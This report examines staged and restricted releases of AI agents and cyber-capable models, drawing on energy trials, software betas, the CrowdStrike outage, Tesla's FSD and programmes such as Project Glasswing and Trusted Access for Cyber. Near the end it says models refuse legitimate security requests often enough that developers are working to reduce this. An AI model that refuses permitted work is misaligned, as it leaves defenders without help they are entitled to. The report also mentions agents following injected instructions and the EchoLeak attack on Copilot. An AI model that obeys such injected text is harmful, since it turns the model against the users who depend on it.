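Allcott tested how wrong a forecast from early sites can be. Opower, an American company, posted reports to households comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. The electricity companies that bought the service ran randomised trials, sending the reports to only some households. By February 2013, they had run 111 trials covering 8.6 million households.

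The first ten included 508,000 households spread across the country, so chance had little effect on their results. Allcott used detailed data from them to predict the average saving in the next 101, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. His two methods of adjustment gave predictions of 1.67% and 1.92%. The actual average was 1.26%, so the first prediction was about a third too high and the second about half too high. In a national programme, these forecasts would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

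The statistical adjustment helped very little. Electric heating was more common in the later homes, and homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, so one method raised the predicted savings when it should have lowered them. Predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated across the 101 later sites.

Electricity companies in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many companies started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save. For-profit companies tended to join later and got smaller savings. Nobody had rigged the early trials. It was sensible to begin where the reports would work best, just as it's sensible to begin an agent preview with customers who have good backups and security staff. But starting with these customers makes the early results look better than the later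 ones will be.

Allcott takes an example from earlier research on surgery that is closer to agent safety because the outcome was death. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the main artery in the neck and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were favourable, and use of the operation nearly doubled. But patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials, and some might have done better with drugs.

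Neither example gives a correction factor for AI agents, and an enterprise preview could also overstate the public failure rate, because companies may give an agent harder jobs and broader permissions than private users do. In the energy trials, half a million participants at ten sites weren't enough to overcome the bias from how the sites were chosen. Allcott still found that randomised trials at other sites gave a better estimate of a site's savings than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself. The remedy is to keep the randomised trials and choose their sites at random too.

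### Which findings apply to the public

A failure during a preview proves that the agent can fail in that way, whoever was using it. A preview without failures is much weaker evidence that it won't fail in public use, because the conditions that cause failures may not have arisen.

Software faults usually affect every user. If an agent pays twice whenever a checkout page reloads, it will do so for both a bank and a student, and one repair will fix it for both. Similarly, the attack that used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, didn't depend on how careful the employee was. A preview that finds no faults is less reassuring about those that depend on equipment or websites the preview customers never used.

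A safety classifier's error rate also carries over from a preview to public use if the material is similar. If it misses 5% of attempts to send a business spreadsheet to an unknown address, it will probably miss about 5% when the spreadsheet holds household bills. It may do much worse on material unlike a business request. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that conversations combining a request with a personal disclosure had grown to a fifth or more of use, and were less often in the country's dominant language. An enterprise preview conducted mainly in business English would test the classifier on few such conversations.

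Deliberate misuse is one of the hardest things to study in an enterprise preview. A man who wants an agent to track down a former partner's new address is unlikely to use his employer's account, where an administrator may see the request. Once he can subscribe for $20 a month, he can make the request without going through his employer. The number of misuse cases among verified companies therefore doesn't show how common misuse would be among the public.

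Over-reliance is also hard to predict from a preview. An employee who accepts an agent's bad advice may have a colleague who notices, and the employer usually bears the loss. Someone who lets an agent manage their savings may have neither protection. People can take months to stop checking an agent that has always been right, so a 12-week preview may end while its users are still careful.

Fraud against individuals may not appear in an enterprise preview. Companies often buy from approved suppliers, so their agents are unlikely to visit a fake shop selling cheap trainers. Criminals also need time to learn what deceives a new agent, and they have little reason to try until many people use it with their own money. Before public release, the developer can study such fraud only by hiring people to attempt it.

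### A preview that would answer more

The most useful addition would be a small random sample of the public. The developer could draw 10,000 accounts across all the plans and countries that the release will cover, and offer them the feature during the enterprise preview. This sample would represent the public better than a waiting list, which attracts enthusiasts. Some people would ignore the offer, but many of them would also ignore the feature after release.

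In the earlier example of expected harm, a million public users lost a total of $32,000 a month, so a sample of 10,000 active users would lose about $320 a month. The enterprise preview was expected to cost $800,000. The developer could reduce the sample's losses by capping payments at $50 and delaying them for a day, and could promise to compensate outsiders as well as users.

Even this small sample could reveal a large error in the forecast. Its members would take 200,000 consequential actions a month. The developer should expect two failures if the agent fails once in 100,000 actions, as the example assumes, and 12 if the public rate is six times higher. A rule that treats six or more failures as a warning would be wrong about 2% of the time in either case, as long as the failures are independent and somebody notices them. The developer should interview some users each month, since people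 without administrators may not report mistakes or even recognise them.

In the enterprise preview, the developer should admit many companies and limit how many sessions each contributes to the results. For every session, it needs to know the type of task and website, the agent's permissions and whether a person approved the actions. Customers could supply these as categories, without handing over transcripts, and the developer could reweight the results to forecast public use. Comparing that forecast with what happened in the public sample would show whether the developer can rely on enterprise previews for the next feature.

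To study over-reliance, the developer could randomly select a second group of public users who don't get the feature yet, and follow both groups for several months. Some people lose money or miss appointments even when they don't use an agent, so the developer needs this comparison to tell how many of these problems the agent causes or prevents.

A public sample exposes some people whom an enterprise-only preview would have kept out, and the people they deal with won't have agreed to the risk. But if the developer goes straight from enterprises to the public, it exposes everyone to the same risks at once. A sample of 10,000 won't attract the criminals who target millions of users, so the stopping rule has to stay in force after general availability, with someone at the developer authorised to switch the feature off.

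## What software beta programmes have shown

Companies that make ordinary software have long tested unfinished versions on volunteers in *beta programmes*. Many also release the finished version in stages. Some have published accounts of what went wrong, and a company previewing an agent could easily repeat several of their mistakes.

### When nobody acts on testers' reports

Microsoft tests new versions of Windows on volunteers called Windows Insiders. On 2 October 2018 it released a Windows 10 update, and some people who installed it lost documents or photographs. Microsoft halted the release after two days. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the reported losses at one in every 10,000 installations and explained the cause.

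Windows lets people move standard folders, such as Documents, to another location, such as a second drive. After an update in April, some people who had done this complained about an extra, empty copy of the folder. In response, Microsoft wrote code to delete the empty copies. Combined with another change in the October update, that code also deleted original folders that still had files in them.

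Windows Insiders had reported missing files before Microsoft released the Windows 10 October 2018 Update. Fortune (2018), citing Engadget, wrote that nobody flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few people. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, says instead that Microsoft's engineers had read the reports but thought they already knew the cause. According to these sources, the reports described the same symptom as complaints about deleted files that the engineers had received a few times a month for two years. The earlier complaints they investigated came from people whom Windows had mistakenly signed in to a temporary account, and whose files were safe in their usual accounts.

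If that account is right, more telemetry might not have helped, because the testers had found the fault and told the company. An agent developer could make the same mistake. If customers have often complained about emails that went wrong because their own requests were vague, an engineer may assume that the next misaddressed email has the same cause.

Microsoft responded by letting Insiders rate how serious a problem was. This should help a rare but severe fault stand out among minor complaints. It would have done less to prevent the misdiagnosis, since people who wrongly believed their files were gone would also have rated the problem severe.

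The staged release limited the damage. Only people who had manually checked for updates could get the update, and few had done so when Microsoft stopped the release. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) puts the number of Windows 10 devices at more than 700 million. At a rate of one loss per 10,000 devices, releasing the update to all of them at once would have destroyed files on about 70,000. The number might have been lower, because people who seek out updates may be more likely to move their folders.

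Microsoft had also skipped its usual trial with the Release Preview group, which normally tests nearly finished versions, and had given that group the update on the same day as the public. It sent the corrected version to Insiders on 9 October and waited until 13 November to release it to the public again.

### How early users differ from everyone else

By November 2018, Microsoft was using a machine learning model to offer updates first to the devices that its data suggested would have no trouble. This protects early users but makes early results look better than later ones, as in the Opower energy trials. Using volunteers can also distort results, and browser makers have measured by how much.

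In 2010 Mozilla surveyed people testing its Firefox 4 browser. More than 30,000 replied, about 7% of the testers. Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reports that 96% of respondents were male, more than three-quarters were under 35, and about 71% rated their technical skill as advanced. Mozilla concluded that its testers were "far from representative" and planned to recruit more women, older people and less technical users.

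Unrepresentative testers can still provide accurate measurements of some things. A year later Mozilla asked people using pre-release versions to share performance data, and fewer than 3% agreed. Nearly every copy of Firefox already reported how long it took to start, so Mozilla could compare the volunteers with almost all users. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) found no significant difference in start-up times. Start-up time probably depends more on the computer than on its owner's habits, whereas an agent's error rate depends more on what people ask it to do.

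Crashes also depend on users' habits. Firefox's crash rate tended to jump just after each release, partly because of the kinds of people who updated first, and this set off many false alarms. *Highlights in building data products at Mozilla* (2020), a data scientist's account, describes a new statistical model that used the pattern of earlier releases as a baseline and raised an alarm only when there was enough evidence of a departure from it. The model also separated the share of users who had any crash from the number of crashes each of those users had, so that a few people with very unstable computers would not look like a widespread fault. This reduced the false alarms. A developer releasing its first agent has no earlier releases to use as a baseline.

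Testers can also make a product look more reliable than it is. Xue, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, studied Windows Vista, which Microsoft had tested on millions of people. Microsoft made thousands of repairs during the test, yet programs seemed to crash or freeze more often with each new version. The researchers suspected that the mix of people using it had changed. Of the computers running an early test version, 18% ran no program from outside Windows in their first 15 days and only 6% ran ten or more. Many testers barely used the system, so they had few chances to see it fail.

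The researchers adjusted the test results for the number of programs people ran and the hours they used the computer. This reduced the error in their predictions by up to 38%, and the Windows organisation adopted the method. It worked partly because Microsoft could measure program count and hours of use on every computer in the sample. Many companies and government agencies had turned the reporting off, so the sample underrepresented the kind of customers that an enterprise preview overrepresents. The method may therefore predict reliability less well for those customers.

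A recent test shows how such an adjustment can fail without much warning. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random selection of devices while letting owners of other, similar devices turn it on themselves. The random group gave the true effect, so the researchers could check whether they would have got the same answer from the volunteers, who used their computers more than other people did.

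Careful adjustment of the volunteers' data gave the right answer for general performance. For the outcome that the feature was designed to change, the data suggested that it became 54% less likely, when the true figure was 43%. Adjusting for everything Microsoft knew about the devices hardly improved this estimate. The estimate also passed a standard check for hidden differences between users, because that check tests only whether such differences could explain away the whole effect. One warning sign was that the known characteristics of the devices explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. An agent developer would probably face the same problem when reweighting its preview results.

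The error can be much larger without adjustment. *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (2015) followed 10.5 million eBay users for a year as they chose when to update the company's product. It called simple comparisons between those who had and hadn't updated "hugely misleading".

Google gets feedback on its Chrome browser from volunteers who use pre-release versions, but its *Understand Chrome Variations* acknowledges that these are mainly developers and other specialists. Google therefore always tests changes on a random share of people using the ordinary version as well. It sometimes also withholds a new feature from 1% of users or fewer for months after everyone else has it, to detect effects that take time to appear. When Chrome introduced a new photo picker, people who had it shared many more images at first, but Google could see how far that increase would shrink only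 after most of the public had been using the picker for months.

### An update that reached every customer at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software for organisations' computers. Its customers are the kind of enterprises that supposedly make good early users because they have technical staff and a professional interest in avoiding failures. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed their Windows computers around the world.

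CrowdStrike released only some of its updates in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files that defined which behaviour the program looked for went out faster and without stages, because CrowdStrike wanted to keep up with attackers. Customers couldn't hold these files back.

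The faulty file belonged to the second kind. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 pieces of information the file required the program to compare and the 20 the program supplied. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing piece. The mismatch had been there since February, but earlier files of this type had accepted any value in the last position, so the program had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's tests had used the same setting.

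Four earlier files had worked without trouble, and CrowdStrike gave that record as one of its reasons for trusting the new one. But none of the four had used the last position, so their success was not evidence that a file using it would work. An agent preview that turns up no problems can mislead in the same way if customers never use the feature under the conditions that make it fail.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was too late for computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows computers running Falcon online had returned to about 99% of its usual level. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and some hospitals postponed procedures. The affected passengers and patients were not CrowdStrike's customers and had probably never heard of the company.

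CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages. A new file goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, and the company pauses at each stage to collect telemetry. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. However, customers that receive a file later go without protection against the newest attacks in the meantime. Agent developers face the same trade-off when they fix a vulnerability to prompt injection.

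Agent developers also make small changes that a preview may never cover. They adjust a classifier, rewrite the agent's standing instructions or move some of its tasks to a cheaper model, as OpenAI did with dots before opening them to Plus subscribers. If a faulty change reaches all customers on the same day, the careful release of the original feature doesn't protect them. CrowdStrike's experience suggests that developers should release every change that can affect an agent's actions in stages, however minor it looks.

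Ordinary business software lets cautious companies adopt new versions last, whereas releasing agents to enterprises first means asking them to go first. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, could choose to run older versions, and the company's fix gave them more ability to delay updates.

### Delta's claim and the liability cap

Delta sued CrowdStrike over its losses, and the case has become a test of how much a supplier owes a large customer. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that the update arrived "without staged deployments". CrowdStrike and Microsoft say the disruption lasted as long as it did because Delta had outdated systems and refused help.

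On 16 May 2025 a Georgia state judge let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge relied partly on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The judge had to read the allegations generously at that stage, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike was at fault.

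Delta may still recover far less than the roughly $500 million it wants. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw out the claims for fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. The 2025 ruling suggests the contract will cap any damages, but it did not decide the amount. Some caps, such as the one in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, do not apply to gross negligence.

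Individuals who sued CrowdStrike in a separate case fared worse. On 20 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the judgment against them in a one-word opinion.

### Screened drivers and unscreened road users

Tesla's access rules were closer than the other companies' to those that agent developers use. Its Full Self-Driving software, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but drivers must always watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla began testing it with a small group of owners in October 2020. From September 2021, others who had paid for the software could apply if they let Tesla score how safely they drove. Tesla admitted those with perfect scores first, then gradually lowered the score required. In November 2022 it removed the score requirement and opened the beta to anyone in North America who had paid for the software.

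The score was a better way to select customers than price alone because it used evidence about each customer. But it mostly measured how people drove, not how well they watched software drive. A careful driver can still lose concentration after the car has driven correctly for an hour. Checking a company's identity or finances is an even less direct test of the skill that matters with an agent, which is noticing one bad action among many good ones.

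In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the beta in the United States because the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane or enter a junction without stopping fully at a stop sign. Tesla repaired the cars by sending them new software. These faults could have endangered people near the highest-scoring drivers too, so the timing of the recall, less than three months after Tesla dropped the score, doesn't mean that less careful newcomers caused it.

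These faults remained at the general release, after more than two years of testing on public roads, and regulators later investigated others. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began examining how FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust. An NHTSA summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and concerns whether the software warns drivers when its cameras can't see properly. Tesla had developed an update for the problem, but CBT News reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

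Nine crashes aren't enough to tell whether FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver, because that depends on how far the cars travelled and in what conditions. Tesla has much of that information, since its cars can send it detailed records. But the regulator suspects that Tesla has under-reported crashes of this kind. In a June letter that drew on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the company of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Detailed records are of limited use to the public if the company that profits from the product decides which figures to publish.

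Other road users took part in Tesla's beta test without agreeing to it. A pedestrian couldn't tell which approaching cars were running the beta, and Tesla's screening of drivers gave her no way to refuse. She benefited if the screening selected careful drivers, but less so each time Tesla lowered the standard. People who aren't customers are in much the same position when an agent developer starts with a few well-supervised customers and later admits everyone.

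### Why companies release early and repair later

Companies face commercial pressure to release products early even when they know the products have faults. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of a software firm choosing when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards.

The main assumption in *Sell First, Fix Later* is that a repair has a fixed cost. Once engineers have written it, sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing. A $300,000 repair, for example, costs $300 per customer with 1,000 customers and 30 cents with a million. In the paper, this gives the firm a reason to release a product with more bugs while the market is small and repair it once the market has grown.

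In the model, early release can be better for society. A monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best. When two firms compete, the one whose product offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm also spends more on fixing them. Several companies now compete to sell agents, so if the model applies, the strongest of them would release early and update often.

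The assumption about repairs holds better for software than for the damage it causes. Microsoft could send corrected code to every Windows user cheaply, but it could only offer people who had lost files free help with recovery, with no guarantee of success. CrowdStrike's customers had to get their crashed computers working again. Tesla's downloads repaired cars but could not help anyone a car had already hit. If each failure causes a loss that no update can reverse, delaying the repair does more harm as the number of users grows.

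Harm to outsiders further weakens the case for early release. Earlier use partly compensates customers for bugs, but a passenger stranded by a supplier's faulty update gets no compensation. When outsiders bear part of the loss, the best release date for society moves later, perhaps later than the date a firm would choose.

*Patching the Cloud* extends this research to software that the seller runs on its own servers. The seller bears more of the cost of defects than it would if customers ran the software themselves. Most agents depend on the developer's servers, so the developer bears the cost of some failures, such as outages, but not necessarily the cost of harm to outsiders.

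### Where agents differ from ordinary software

Much of this experience applies to agents. Like these products, they work on a very wide range of computers and websites, change often and attract unusual people as early users. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw an agent at least as quickly as CrowdStrike withdrew its file.

Google has a useful precaution for parts that run on a customer's computer, such as a browser extension. Chrome regularly downloads settings that can turn features off, but some companies block those downloads. If a feature were on by default, as is usual, these companies would be the last still exposed to a dangerous fault. Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) explains that risky features instead stay off unless the downloaded settings turn them on. A company that blocks the downloads then never gets the feature,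 and Google can still switch it off for everyone who has it.

Unlike the software in these cases, an agent may respond differently to the same request. The Windows update deleted files when somebody had moved a folder and left files behind, so engineers could set up a computer that way and study the fault. Delta argues that one test computer would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's error. An agent may handle a request correctly 99 times and choose the wrong recipient the next. At that failure rate, by the rule of three, engineers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After a repair, they would need about as many attempts without a failure to be fairly confident that it had worked. A tester whose report they can't reproduce is easy to dismiss, as the Insiders were.

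Agents also differ from browsers in their exposure to prompt injection. Browsers have always faced hostile websites, but a browser mostly displays the words on a page, while an agent may follow instructions in them. People outside the test also adapt to a new feature. The early rise in photo sharing on Chrome faded because websites changed their upload forms once the new photo picker was available. Those changes were helpful, but the changes criminals make in response to a popular agent will be harmful.

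Software releases have already caused irreversible losses, including deleted files, cancelled flights and car crashes, so these losses set agents apart less than they may first appear to. The newer problem is that agents could cause them more often. People install major Windows updates occasionally, while agents send messages and make payments every day.

A computer crash is obvious within seconds, so CrowdStrike can learn a lot from a short pause before it sends an update to more customers. An agent developer needs longer pauses between stages, because a mortgage broker's client might not discover for weeks that a stranger has her loan file.

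## Leaks, substitutes and people left without access

A developer can pause between release stages for as long as it likes, but meanwhile some people without access will use another company's agent, and a few may get into the restricted one without permission. The main worry with an agent that books travel is accidents, whereas with a model that can break into computers, it is that criminals will get such a model before anyone has repaired the flaws it can find. Some organisations can use the model to protect everybody else, which gives the developer a better reason for choosing them as its first customers than the price they pay.

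### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In tests, the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them. Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and reports that about 40 other organisations also got access.

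Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners benefits more people than an ordinary enterprise preview does. When a mortgage broker tries out an agent, the broker saves time while its clients bear much of the risk. When Mozilla fixes flaws in its Firefox browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May.

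On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic therefore chose customers largely by how many outsiders they could protect. Restricting access by price or through ordinary business contracts does not select customers on that basis.

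In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview.

The Next Web reported that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment on the day Anthropic announced it. Each organisation a developer admits has its own employees and suppliers, so growing from 50 organisations to 200 creates more places where access can leak.

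### How many flaws people have repaired

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. Outsiders can't easily count the partners' repairs. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public record, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. That record covers *open-source* software that Anthropic scans itself. Anyone may use and adapt this code, and volunteers often maintain it.

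The table compares figures from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) quoted most of the May figures in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
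| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic said the number of repairs was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before the details of a flaw become public. That period has now passed for the flaws reported by 22 May, so it no longer explains the low number of repairs among them. Even if all 629 repairs were for those flaws, about three-fifths of the early reports would still have no known repair more than five months later.

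VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs, fewer than the 629, which include repairs that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. The lower count covers only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which gives it a reason to criticize harshly, but even by the higher count, seven in eight reports have no known repair.

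Some of those reports may not need a fix. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that was only about a sixth of the total. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

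Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Enterprise customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of the beta of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies controlling their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Early access is therefore most useful to organisations that can fix the flaws they find.

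Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had helped find more than 100,000 flaws by October. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Glasswing remains the best evidence that serving selected organisations first can protect outsiders, but that evidence is much stronger for Firefox users than for people who depend on software with one or two unpaid maintainers.

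### Verifying individuals as well as companies

OpenAI responded to the same danger by restricting access less than Anthropic did. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it expanded Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasts this with the about 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

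OpenAI could admit more people partly because it let everyone use its main model and limited the security work that the model would do for them, whereas Anthropic withheld the whole model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a flaw that was already public. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw, but offers help with detecting and repairing it. It will write the code for a verified defender who wants to check that a repair works on their own systems. Approved users of GPT-5.5-Cyber can also run the test against a live system if they have permission. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, rather than to be more skilled.

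Verification alone may not be enough to get full access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns of limits for customers with zero data retention, and for those who reach the models through another company's platform, because OpenAI may not see who is using them or why. A bank with an excellent security team could therefore get less access than a freelance tester who lets OpenAI keep records. OpenAI has since partly addressed this by letting customers with zero retention use its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, if they have approval and set up Private Safety Processing, which checks records without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

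The programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has also become less open to individuals as the models have improved. In November 2026 OpenAI listed two tiers. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only approved organisations can apply for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, relaxes its security restrictions only for Red customers. A skilled researcher who works alone can use the model, but normally can't get the relaxed restrictions that a company's security team can.

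Anthropic has moved the other way. In October it opened three levels of access to qualifying security teams, all of which include its most capable models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The two companies started from opposite positions but now run rather similar schemes. The public gets a strong model that blocks much security work, and vetted defenders face fewer blocks.

### The preview that the US government limited

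On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, each approved by the US government. Two White House offices had asked for the restriction while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. It quotes a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

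Anthropic had already suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month under a Commerce Department directive, so even organisations it had vetted lost the newer Mythos model for a time. By 21 August, Mythos 5 was available again and Anthropic was adding it to Claude Security, according to its announcement *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making the arrangement routine. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that government approval of each customer keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limit because it thought cooperating was the best route to a general release within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had expected to stagger the release but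 not to need approval for every customer.

The government's involvement has some merit. A developer loses revenue while it waits, and the people whom a misused model would harm have no say in the developer's decisions. A government at least has a duty to them, but approving 20 companies is a crude way to fulfill it. OpenAI wanted the preview to show how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work, and 20 companies can't represent the range of people who do security work. OpenAI relied mainly on other tests to see whether attackers could beat the safeguards. It had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks, and it also used outside human testers.

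### Differential access

Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber are both forms of *differential access*, which means controlling who can use AI with advanced security abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The developer first assesses what the model can do for each side. It then decides what it wants to protect, and judges possible users by how safely they can handle the tool and how many other people depend on them. It uses these assessments to choose among three approaches, which have no sharp boundaries between them.

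| Approach | When it suits | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The model adds little to what attackers can do | Releases it openly and helps defenders adopt it | Free security scans for open-source projects |
| Manage access | Misuse is a serious risk, but many defenders need the tool | Checks identities, limits uses and monitors them | Trusted Access for Cyber |
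| Deny by default | The model could give attackers abilities that few governments have | Admits a few vetted defenders under close control | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

Important defenders often lack the means to use the tool safely. A water company may serve a million people with only two security staff. If the developer gives such a company a dangerous model, somebody may steal the login, but withholding the model leaves the million customers exposed. A trusted specialist could instead run the model against the company's systems, with permission, and hand over only the findings. Anthropic began doing something close to this in October, when it started sending engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport.

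The framework is less useful for a shopping agent. Letting some customers buy groceries with it first can't make everyone else safer, so the good argument for Glasswing doesn't automatically justify giving a bank early access to an agent that sends payments.

### When people use something else

Meta had offered a rival agent, Muse, for about three weeks when OpenAI launched dots on its more expensive plans in September 2026. CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. A Plus subscriber in either country who waited 64 days for dots could have used Muse throughout.

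Whether the gate still reduces harm depends on how many excluded people switch to another agent and how risky that agent is. In the illustrative example, a million public users would lose a total of $32,000 a month. If 40% of them use an equally risky rival instead, the gate prevents $19,200 of that loss. If the rival is two and a half times as risky, the gate does not change total harm, and if the rival is even riskier, the gate increases it.

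We can't tell from the number of Muse accounts how many belonged to people waiting for dots, and there is no reason to assume Muse is less safe. But agents differ in how well they resist attacks, as Trajectory Labs found when it compared auto mode with OpenAI's similar reviewer. A developer should worry more about driving people to a competitor if its own safeguards are unusually good than if they are poor.

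Models refuse legitimate security requests often enough that both companies are trying to reduce these refusals. A tester whose request is refused can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no developer can monitor the work or switch the model off. Criminals can do the same without needing an employer's permission.

### Researchers, small firms and maintainers

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the most advanced security tools. Glasswing included about 200 organisations in June, which is at most about one in a thousand of those. Starting with the makers of widely used software is sensible, but attackers don't have to follow the same order. A small company that makes appointment software for clinics could be an easier target than Microsoft because nobody has scanned its code.

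A small firm can get some protection without passing the checks itself, because OpenAI's rules let an approved security company test a client's systems with the client's permission. But the firm has to know it needs a test and be able to pay for one.

Open-source maintainers have a different complaint. Many did not ask to join, but volunteers still have to do part of the work of checking what powerful tools like the partners' find. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were short of people, and some asked it to slow down. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

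Excluding researchers also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details behind its figures and expected people to trust it. Anthropic argues that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would endanger everyone who uses the software. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from every independent researcher, since researchers could check the findings in confidence.

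Some outsiders tested Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish. But outsiders needed Anthropic's permission to test it, and a developer that chooses its own testers can exclude those most likely to report unfavorable results.

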